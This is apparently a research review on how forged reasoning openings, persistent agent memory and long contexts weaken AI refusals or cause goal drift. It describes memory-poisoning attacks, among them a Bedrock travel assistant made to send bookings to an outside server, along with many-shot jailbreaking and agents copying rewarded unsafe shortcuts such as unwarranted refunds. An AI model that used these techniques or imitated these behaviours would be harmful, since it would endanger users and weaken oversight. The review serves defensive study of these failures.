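Models may differ in when they decide whether to refuse. According to *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, a small DeepSeek model makes its refusal decisions within its reasoning. The early part of the reasoning may matter most, since *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) restored safe answers by adjusting a model's internal activity only during the first steps. Kwon's experiments on ordinary replies also located the failure early in the reply.

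### Reasoning that starts with someone else's words

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* that the scratchpad affects the answer, which the results so far left in doubt. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe and the safest of five DeepSeek-distilled models and made other models continue from them. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT.

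| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the least safe model | Opening from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B (least safe) | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-32B (safest) | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (separate family) | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The unsafe opening lowered every score, and the largest model's score fell the most. The safe opening greatly helped the weakest models but barely helped the 14-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-4B was safer than either source, and both openings made it less safe.

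These figures are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. When a model writes its own scratchpad, the text usually agrees with the inclination it already had at the end of the request, so there is little left to change. An opening written by another model can contradict that inclination, which makes the text's influence visible. On this reading, a model's own reasoning about whether to refuse usually doesn't change the answer, but reasoning supplied by someone else can. Supplied reasoning includes the forged reasoning that an agent reads in web pages, which gives it the kind of premise that self-jailbreaking models invent.

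Other work supports the first half of this reading. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* found that on most of its tasks, a probe could predict a model's answer before the reasoning began, and that altering the signal flipped the answer more than half the time. The models then sometimes made up false premises to fit the new answer. The model here may likewise have invented the security professional to fit a decision it was already making.

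In a model already trained to misbehave, the scratchpad text itself had only a modest effect. Reusing scratchpads that had led to misaligned answers raised the rate of such answers by about 8%, according to the blog post *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*.

How much the answer depends on the reasoning also varies with the task. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave 11 models hints to the answers to test questions. The models often used a simple hint without acknowledging it in their reasoning, but seldom did so when using the hint required computation. A decision to refuse needs no long calculation, so a model can make it without the scratchpad. An agent planning a harmful task with many steps probably needs the scratchpad, so its written reasoning is more likely to be a cause of what it does.

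### Practice at recovering

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice with bad openings, as Qi and colleagues pointed out for replies. Peng and colleagues added that practice for scratchpads. During reinforcement learning, they began the model's scratchpad with flawed reasoning from another model on half of the safety prompts: unsafe reasoning for harmful requests and overcautious reasoning for harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the model learned only from the tokens it wrote itself, so it had to depart from the opening to earn a high reward.

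On StrongREJECT with unsafe openings, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe answers 45.1% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts raised this to 79.2%, and the new method to 98.7%. On one test of harmless requests that look suspicious, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the model's helpfulness from 90.4% to 78.0%, while the new method raised it to 91.9%. The new method did not show the trade-off that Ri and colleagues found in existing defenses, perhaps because its training also included practice at recovering from needless refusals.

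When Peng and colleagues used openings with safe reasoning instead of unsafe reasoning, the model ended up less safe than with no openings at all, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing them. Using unsafe openings on every safety prompt also worked less well than using them on half, because the model then never practiced starting safely by itself.

In the harshest test, they replaced the entire scratchpad with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to answer without first writing a correction. The Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. So besides teaching the model to correct its reasoning, the training had made its answers depend less on that reasoning, as the 50 examples apparently did in Yong and Bach's work.

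It is still unclear which bad openings are best to train on. *Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that fixed examples from outside the model limit what it learns, and instead trains the model on its own unsafe reasoning. In mathematics, *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports a gain of five percentage points in resistance to misleading openings with no loss of accuracy, but the error bars overlap substantially with those of a comparison model.

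### Edits that models fail to notice

A model might also protect itself by noticing that someone else wrote part of its reasoning. In November 2025, Cywiński and colleagues tested this informally in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* by editing the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on math problems. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the models rarely flagged the edits, though they were more likely to notice ones that contradicted instructions or affected decisions.

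Napa and colleagues ran a larger test on four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They edited half of the scratchpads and asked each model whether someone had changed its reasoning. The models did no better than chance when they weren't warned that this might happen. They did modestly better with a warning, but often not by a statistically significant margin, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the scratchpad.

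The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that a step had changed and asked which one. Accuracy was in the low single digits for deleted or paraphrased steps, but between 42.5% and 89.5% for an inserted step unrelated to the problem. The models seem to notice a step because it is out of place, not because someone else wrote it. They would probably miss an inserted excuse for complying with a harmful request, because it fits the surrounding reasoning.

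Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, used software to alter models' answers rather than their scratchpads, replacing every "the" with an unrelated word as 19 open models wrote. The words that followed became harder for all 19 models to predict, so the change registered internally, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Some models treated the substituted word as their own mistake. After one model gave a correct answer, the substitution inserted "Rowboat", and the model apologized and said it had meant to say something else.

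*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 4.5 detects tampered reasoning more often, but that detection and resistance often did not occur together. Models can also recover without detecting tampering. The models that Peng and colleagues trained only had to depart from a bad line of reasoning, whether or not they had written it.

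## Memories of past tasks that weaken refusals

Persistent memory can also bring an agent's earlier work into a later task. Software stores notes or task records outside the model and adds them to later contexts. These records can make agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, even when every stored task was harmless.

### How persistent memory works

When a task ends, the software usually has a language model condense the record. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service, the model summarizes what the user wanted and what the assistant did. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. Research systems tend to store more general lessons. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable sequences of steps from past tasks, and ReasoningBank writes short items of advice, each with a title, a description and a few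 sentences of detail. Other agents save whole procedures in files called skills.

When a new task arrives, the software typically looks for records of similar ones. The agent in *MemoryGraft* (2025) ranks stored requests by the words they share with the new request and by closeness in meaning, measured with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). The software adds the best matches to the context, along with their associated reasoning or actions. If the agent succeeds at the new task, the software stores a record of that task as well. Bedrock instead gives the agent its summaries at the start of every session.

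Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's output as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)]),$$

where $x$ is the new task, $M(x)$ is the set of retrieved records and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed. If memory changes what the agent does, it does so only through the text in the context.

That text can enter the prompt at a high rank. In ReasoningBank's prompts, the records come between the system instructions and the task. Bedrock puts its summary inside the system instructions, which can give text from a web page the highest rank. Compaction can also raise the rank of such text.

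### Why a stored success is also a precedent

A record of a past success shows that the agent received a certain request, took certain steps and succeeded. It is also an example of how the agent handles such requests, and it is in the context because the past request resembles the current one. The surrounding prompt often includes an invitation to learn from it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) notes that agents which learn from experience tend to repeat successful patterns they retrieve, a tendency *MemoryGraft* calls the semantic imitation heuristic.

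Memory systems mostly choose which records to keep based on their usefulness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that if this selection omits safety constraints, it can keep lessons whose safety assumptions don't hold for the next task. For example, advice to keep going until the code runs is sound for fixing a bug, but would be dangerous if the agent applied it to writing a computer virus.

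### A coding agent before and after 50 tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and distilled its experience into strategies. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the accumulated memory in its context.

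The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without memory and 54.4% with it, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues describe the fall in refusals as 45%, which is correct both in percentage points (45.0) and as a relative decrease (45.3%).

Out of 160 requests, refusals fell from 159 to 87, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 requests produced neither, because the grading scale has intermediate scores for code that is irrelevant, incomplete or poor. The agent stopped refusing in more cases than it produced what the user wanted.

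Memory also raised the share of software problems the agent solved from 46% to 60%. This makes the results harder to interpret, since a more capable agent may also write better malware, but greater capability can't explain why refusals fell.

The prompt with memory also told the agent that it could learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one. Some of the effect may come from that instruction, and Shao and colleagues didn't test a neutral text of the same length. When they added a warning that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 points lost, and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the software problems.

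A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed a similar decline with a different memory system and a different set of coding tasks. Its refusal rate on the malicious requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

### Shortcuts that earned high ratings

Shao and colleagues also wrote memories by hand to see whether agents would copy a shortcut that had been rewarded. They built 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included three past successes, three past failures and a new request for the agent. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a refund, because refunds had earned high satisfaction scores. In another, a user reported a gunshot wound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

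None of the seven models behaved this way without memory. With it, the number of unsafe answers in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges disagreed with the automated judge on at most two cases per model.

Most of these failures don't fit the definition of suppressed behavior, because training doesn't teach a model to avoid actions such as giving refunds. In the customer-service cases, the prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had achieved it, so an agent that gave a refund was pursuing the goal in its instructions. Models resisted more often when the request was plainly wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused to say when to steal from a grandmother's retirement account to buy cryptocurrency, and noted that the past successes all involved people investing their own money.

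In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its conduct was stable until it suddenly deteriorated at round 60. In the ten rounds before that, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Shao and colleagues infer that a single incident can set a lasting pattern, although they tested the agent with only ten questions at a time.

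Most newer models are no more resistant. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 40 cases of the same kind. In customer service, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% without memory to 100% with it, and nine other models reached 90% or 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without memory. The other ten models already gave unsafe answers to 40–80% of the sales cases without memory, so those cases are less informative about memory's effect.

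A warning in the prompt had inconsistent effects. It lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service, and it made two models worse in sales. The figures appear to be based on ten cases per field, so a change of 10 or 20 points may mean little.

### Harmless experience on three benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested agents whose past experience was all harmless, unlike the hand-written memories, which contained bad precedents. Agents with Agent Workflow Memory learned from 812 ordinary web tasks or 269 safe household tasks. They then faced harmful requests from three benchmarks: BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench for web agents, and SafeAgentBench for agents controlling a simulated household robot. The table gives attack success rates before and after the agents received their memories.

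| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
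| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Some of the increases are small (BrowserART has only 100 tasks, so Claude's 6-point increase is six tasks), but chance is unlikely to explain why every rate rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ignored every hand-written shortcut in the Shanghai tests, also became less safe here.

ReasoningBank, which keeps adding to its memory as the agent works, produced a similar rise that came early and did not reverse. In the longest run, over 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, attack success rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Giving the agent more records at a time also made it less safe.

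Zhao and colleagues ran a control that the coding-agent experiment lacked. For five models, they replaced the retrieved records with additional system instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, the average attack success rate was 41.2% without memory, 53.4% with it and 42.6% with the longer instructions. On SafeAgentBench, the averages were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%. The extra length therefore explains little or none of the increase. In the published example, the added text mostly repeats the order to plan and carry out the task, so repeating that order doesn't seem to be enough to produce the increase either.

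The records themselves are bland. In one household test, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, which is a fire hazard. It retrieved advice to identify and activate key components, locate and move objects in a logical sequence, and break a task into steps. It cited all three pieces of advice and then planned to carry out the request.

Three annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to advice about carrying out tasks, either general or specific to actions like lighting things. In the rest, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, and the agent had been safe before only because it failed to produce a usable plan. These formatting cases made up at most 17% of the total on BrowserART but 18–39% on SafeAgentBench, so SafeAgentBench's household figures overstate how much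 memory weakened the agents' judgment.

Even with that correction, the results support the weak form of the forced-prefix idea. The records contain no order to do anything harmful and no false claim of permission, and a different text of the same length had little effect. However, the records work differently from a prefix because they don't begin the harmful act. They seem to strengthen a general tendency to proceed with the task. They are also phrased as advice, so a model that follows them is still obeying a very general instruction.

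### Ordinary tasks that made agents safer

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found the opposite effect in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks and then decide how to handle a harmful request in the same session. Every model became safer, with the share of safe outcomes rising from 5.7% to 57.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 91.8% for the largest Gemma 4 model tested. Safety also improved on Agent-SafetyBench, where Zhao and colleagues had found that stored memories made agents less safe.

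If past compliance set a precedent, completing 20 tasks should have made the agent less likely to refuse the next request. Sun and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the agent's real replies with stock agreements such as "Sure, I can help." Llama-3.3-70B still improved from 25% to 86%, more than it did with its real replies. Replacing the replies also made agents less useful, so some of this apparent safety may reflect a reduced ability to act. Sun and colleagues suggest that a series of ordinary requests activates the model's "agent persona" and the caution that goes with it.

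The two results may be compatible because the model reads different text in each case. In a session, it sees a list of separate requests, each with its own outcome. A memory system extracts a common lesson about how to succeed, and the prompt recommends that lesson for the next task. This would mean that the distillation weakens refusals. Giving one model the same 20 tasks, once as a conversation and once as distilled advice, could test this, but neither study did so.

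### The cost of remembering refusals

A deployed agent will also receive harmful requests, and its memory may record how it dealt with them. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlled which records the agent stored. Attack success kept rising when the agent stored only cases where it had carried out the harmful task. Storing only refusals largely removed this rise, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Storing a mixture of both also limited attack success, but again made the agent less useful. The pattern held for all four models tested.

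This would be expected if agents treat records as precedents. A stored refusal makes the agent more likely to refuse in the next similar case, including cases that only look similar. This also suggests that the harm from stored successes isn't due to a special weakness in safety training, because memory can make the agent either more or less likely to refuse.

The trade-off may be avoidable. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety memory for a guard model, which screens requests. Adding the memory cut wrongful refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests and from 56.9% to 33.5% on another. The guard blocked about the same share of plainly harmful requests (89.5% before and 89.7% after). But an agent has to carry out requests as well as screen them, so it may not benefit in the same way.

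### Planted orders

In the examples so far, the memories were either the agents' own or written by researchers to resemble them. An attacker can also get text into memory, usually through a document or web page that the agent reads. The planted text may be an instruction, such as to forward every future booking, or a record of a past success that involved an unsafe step. The instruction is a delayed prompt injection. Only the record resembles a prefix, because it gives the agent something to repeat without telling it to.

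Unit 42 showed that an attacker could plant instructions in the memory of a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. A user asked the assistant to read a malicious page. Nothing unusual happened in that session, but the automatic summary listed the attacker's instructions as one of the conversation's topics. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to an outside server.

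By then the page and the conversation were gone, and only the summary remained. It reappeared in the system instructions, with nothing to show that a stranger had written some of it. Unit 42 gives no success rate and tested with Bedrock's protective filters off. Amazon responded that turning them on provides effective protection.

For an attack of this kind to succeed, the software has to store the planted text, retrieve it for a later task and have the model act on it:

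$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Studies often report separately whether an attack gets text into memory and whether that text influences later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful once its text is in memory, and calculates influence on later sessions only for those attacks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that an earlier attack's reported rates, over 95% for storage and over 70% for success on most datasets, came largely from idealized settings.

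*Hidden in Memory* (2026) multiplies the success rates of the stages to get an end-to-end rate. When the later request was related to the planted memory, attacks on the model's answers succeeded 41–74% of the time and attacks on an agent's actions succeeded 3–66% of the time, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% and 5%, respectively. In the action tests, this gap arose mainly because the search found the planted memory for 94–98% of related requests but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask for later.

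The attack can easily plant memories, even in commercial assistants. In 25 attempts on each, it planted the intended memory 24 times in ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 times in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 times in Kimi K2.6. These checks covered only whether the memory was stored, not what the assistants later did with it.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) compared five memory systems and found large differences in how far planted text reached into later tasks. One of them, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from each session. Only 60.75% of insertions into Mem0 succeeded, possibly because the extraction dropped some of the planted text. Planting the text halfway through a task instead of earlier generally weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

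In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories moved the responses of ten undefended agents toward the attacker's chosen target 55–67% of the time. The same agents completed 91–97% of their tasks correctly when nobody had tampered with their memory, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the weakness. Movement toward the attacker's target suggests obedience or belief in a false statement, either of which can occur without a suppressed behavior returning.

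### Planted habits

*MemoryGraft* is the clearest case of an attack that uses memory to give an agent unsafe habits. The attacker adds records of supposedly successful tasks to the agent's memory, and the agent later retrieves them for similar tasks and imitates the unsafe procedures in them. The records don't need to contain a command, because the agent treats its memories as trustworthy and copies procedures recorded as successful.

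*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces such habits from the task that created them to the tasks that repeated them. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends configuration files to a team server, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, and the agent sends that person's private settings to the server's outside address.

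The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a fresh session. The researchers deleted everything except the agent's saved skills between tasks, and they had checked that a clean agent handled the harmless tasks safely. Any new harm in the final session therefore had to come through the skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the final session.

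This shows that a habit can outlast the instruction that started it. It is weaker evidence that memory brings back suppressed behavior, because Mao and colleagues built the harmful tasks around patterns that had already succeeded against an agent with no skills, so in many cases there was no refusal to overcome. A skill is also as much a set of directions as a record, so an agent that follows one is partly obeying it. Saved skills also made agents complete more of the harmful tasks themselves in 17 of the 21 combinations, which is more relevant here. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and other models may behave differently.

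In tests on one agent, OpenClaw, checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them reduced harm in the final session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The check deletes or narrows unsafe steps and keeps the rest of the procedure. This is possible because memories are stored between tasks, so software can edit them before the model reads them.

In *The Envelope Layer*, a model given conflicting stored experiences stopped reusing either, rather than choosing one or compromising between them. A planted success may therefore stop influencing an agent that also retrieves a genuine record of the same kind of task. A forced prefix can't be offset this way, because only one text can open the reply.

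## Long runs and drift inherited from another agent

An agent can also gradually depart from its assigned goal within a single long task, even without stored memory. Researchers call this goal drift. A long context can cause it in two ways. The first is loss, in which the instruction that set the goal is so far back that it has little influence, or the software drops it when summarizing the conversation. The second is precedent, in which the instruction is still in the context but the later record shows different conduct, and the model continues that conduct.

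Drift can come from a lost instruction or from precedent. Only precedent works like a forced prefix, because both leave the instruction in place and give the model something to continue. Restating a lost instruction should undo most of the drift. A reminder should help less when the agent is following precedent, because the instruction has been in its context all along.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

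The best-known demonstration that earlier turns can set a precedent used chat models. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then ended it with another harmful question. Five dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently produced harmful answers. On requests about weapons, disinformation and similar subjects, the rate of harmful replies was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

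Success followed a power law. If $n$ is the number of dialogues, then

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n)] = C n^{-\alpha} + K,$$

where $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ measures how fast the model picks up the pattern, and $K$ is a lower limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C = 20$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With four dialogues, the right-hand side is $20/2 = 10$, and a typical harmful reply has a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. With 256 dialogues, it is $20/16 = 1.25$, and the probability is about 0.29.

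Safety training made harmful replies less likely at the start, which corresponds to a higher $C$, but it did not lower $\alpha$. In the example, if $C$ doubles to 40, an attacker needs 1,024 dialogues instead of 256 to reach the same 0.29. Training a model to refuse this particular attack also only delayed it, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

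Harmless tasks followed the same kind of power law, which suggests that the attack relies on models' general ability to learn from examples in context. Kwon similarly attributed the effect of forced prefixes to ordinary continuation. The examples also had to be varied, apparently because a varied record conveys a general habit of complying. Dialogues about discrimination alone didn't make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but a mixture of every subject except deception did.

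### Length without examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, argue that these attacks work mainly because of the context's length, rather than the harmful examples in it. They gave Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models an instruction designed to elicit harmful answers, then filled the context with up to 128,000 tokens of harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues or meaningless filler. On the Llama models, harmless dialogues weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones, and filler often did too. When the opening instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The results therefore show how length affects an existing jailbreak, but are weaker evidence about long contexts in general.

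Context length alone has inconsistent effects on how often agents refuse harmful tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens after a harmful task. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, while GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the results section. At 200,000 tokens, Grok also failed every harmless task, so it was less dangerous even though it refused less often.

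There is little evidence on current models. The eight written-out examples that influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro had no effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and none of these studies tested hundreds of examples on a model released in 2026.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, included a control for length in their study of goal drift. Their agent manages the portfolio of a fictional fund. The system prompt tells it either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies the fund owns. The stocks fall into two groups, so that serving one goal means neglecting the other. Each step represents a quarter, in which the agent reads the news and its email and then trades.

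In one setting, the agent reads news and emails that contain arguments against its assigned goal but no orders to change it. In another, the system prompt assigns the opposite goal first. For example, the agent has to earn profits until the fund reaches $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions.

The four models date from 2024. Pressure alone caused little drift when the system prompt told them to ignore everything except the goal. The models had more trouble switching goals, and drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. Agents generally did worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

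To test whether distance from the instruction explained the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and hardly grew with length. To test whether the agent was following the precedent of its earlier turns, they kept the user's messages but replaced each of the agent's turns with a meaningless sentence. An agent that copied these replies would stop trading and receive the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to copy the replies most.

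Arike and colleagues therefore name pattern-matching as the main cause, though they call this second test only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Copying gibberish is also quite different from adopting a goal. Still, pattern-matching does explain why pressure alone had a weak effect. An agent that starts out correctly adds another correct example to its context at every step, which helps it keep to its goal.

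By the same logic, a run that starts badly should stay bad. Arike and colleagues tested this by having each model continue from the other's record. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's first phase than when it continued its own. Claude, which had not bought the wrong stocks before, did so when it continued GPT-4o mini's first phase. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

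### Taking over a weaker agent's run

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the swap with newer models. They measure drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the opposite one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. If an agent told to maximize profits has \$7 million of its \$10 million in high-growth stocks and \$3 million in low-emission stocks, then

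$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{7 - 3}{10} = 0.3.$$

When all the money is invested, the score is the share of it in the wrong stocks. The score depends only on the current portfolio, so it can return to zero if the agent corrects itself.

Under pressure to cut emissions, GPT-4o-mini drifted within 30 steps, while every newer model kept its drift at or near zero. Menon and colleagues then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. The system prompt still contained the instruction to maximize profits and sell any investments that no longer served that goal.

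Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. In one run, Qwen described a stock as "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", an aim that appears nowhere in its instructions. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

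Length can't be the main explanation, because the same models had kept to the goal for 30 steps when the record was their own. But the new agent inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio as well as its pattern of behavior, so it would keep a high drift score even if it did nothing. The inherited portfolio can't explain why Qwen and Gemini made the drift worse, but it may explain much of the drift in models that named the right goal.

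Some of the drift came from misunderstanding. When Menon and colleagues removed the sentence about existing investments from the system prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer kept fully to the goal.

The evidence also comes from few runs. Menon and colleagues used ten random seeds per experiment, results varied widely between seeds, and every takeover in this test started from the same GPT-4o-mini run. They didn't run a control in which the new agent received the same history presented as a report on a previous manager's work.

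### Switched and reversed goals

Menon and colleagues also tested agents that had to minimize emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then notice for themselves when to switch to pursuing profits. Most newer models switched with little drift when they handled the whole run. In the takeover version, GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and the next ten steps before a newer model replaced it. After the 16-step phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

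Most of the other models spent new money on the right stocks but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its entire budget. But it is weak evidence that the models were following precedent, since they had stopped doing what the record showed and had only failed to undo it.

The clearest evidence that precedent influences a model's behavior comes from a test without a second agent. A model pursued profits for 15 steps, as instructed. The researchers then changed the system prompt to require lower emissions, without announcing the change, and ran ten more steps. Although the new instruction was complete and in the highest-ranked position, Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. With reasoning, Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my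 mandate". The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

Gemini's standard version adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift but readily abandoned its own earlier goal, although Menon and colleagues had expected models to be especially prone to follow their own past messages. In both tests, the news and emails pushed in the same direction as the record, so neither test shows how the record would affect a model without that pressure.

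### Obedience and drift

A model that reliably ranks the system message above everything else might resist drift. To test this, Menon and colleagues used a system prompt that demanded profits, then a user message that demanded lower emissions, with no other pressure. They counted a run as following the system prompt if its average drift was below 0.2.

| Model | Keeps its goal after taking over the drifting run | Adopts a reversed goal | Follows the system prompt over the user |
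|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Not consistently | Usually | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | Third most often |

Qwen ranked just behind the two GPT models in obeying the system prompt but was among the most prone to drift. Gemini usually followed the user, yet adopted a reversed system prompt without difficulty. Seven models are too few to measure a correlation, but Qwen's results show that such obedience is not enough to prevent drift. This makes sense if drift comes from precedent, because the instruction hierarchy determines which of two commands a model should obey, and a record of past trades contains no commands.

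The effect was weaker in a second environment, where the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room and is told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however sick they are. News reports and patient deaths push the agent to treat the sickest first. Drift is the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible number. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini in the pressure test, every newer model except Qwen returned to the assigned rule. In the goal-switching test, only Qwen and the standard version of Gemini failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio, though they used only five seeds in this environment.

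### Instructions lost in summaries

In all these tests the goal stayed in the system prompt. But users often give instructions in the conversation itself, and an agent can lose these when it compacts a long conversation into a summary. Most popular agents do this, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated summaries can make it less accurate.

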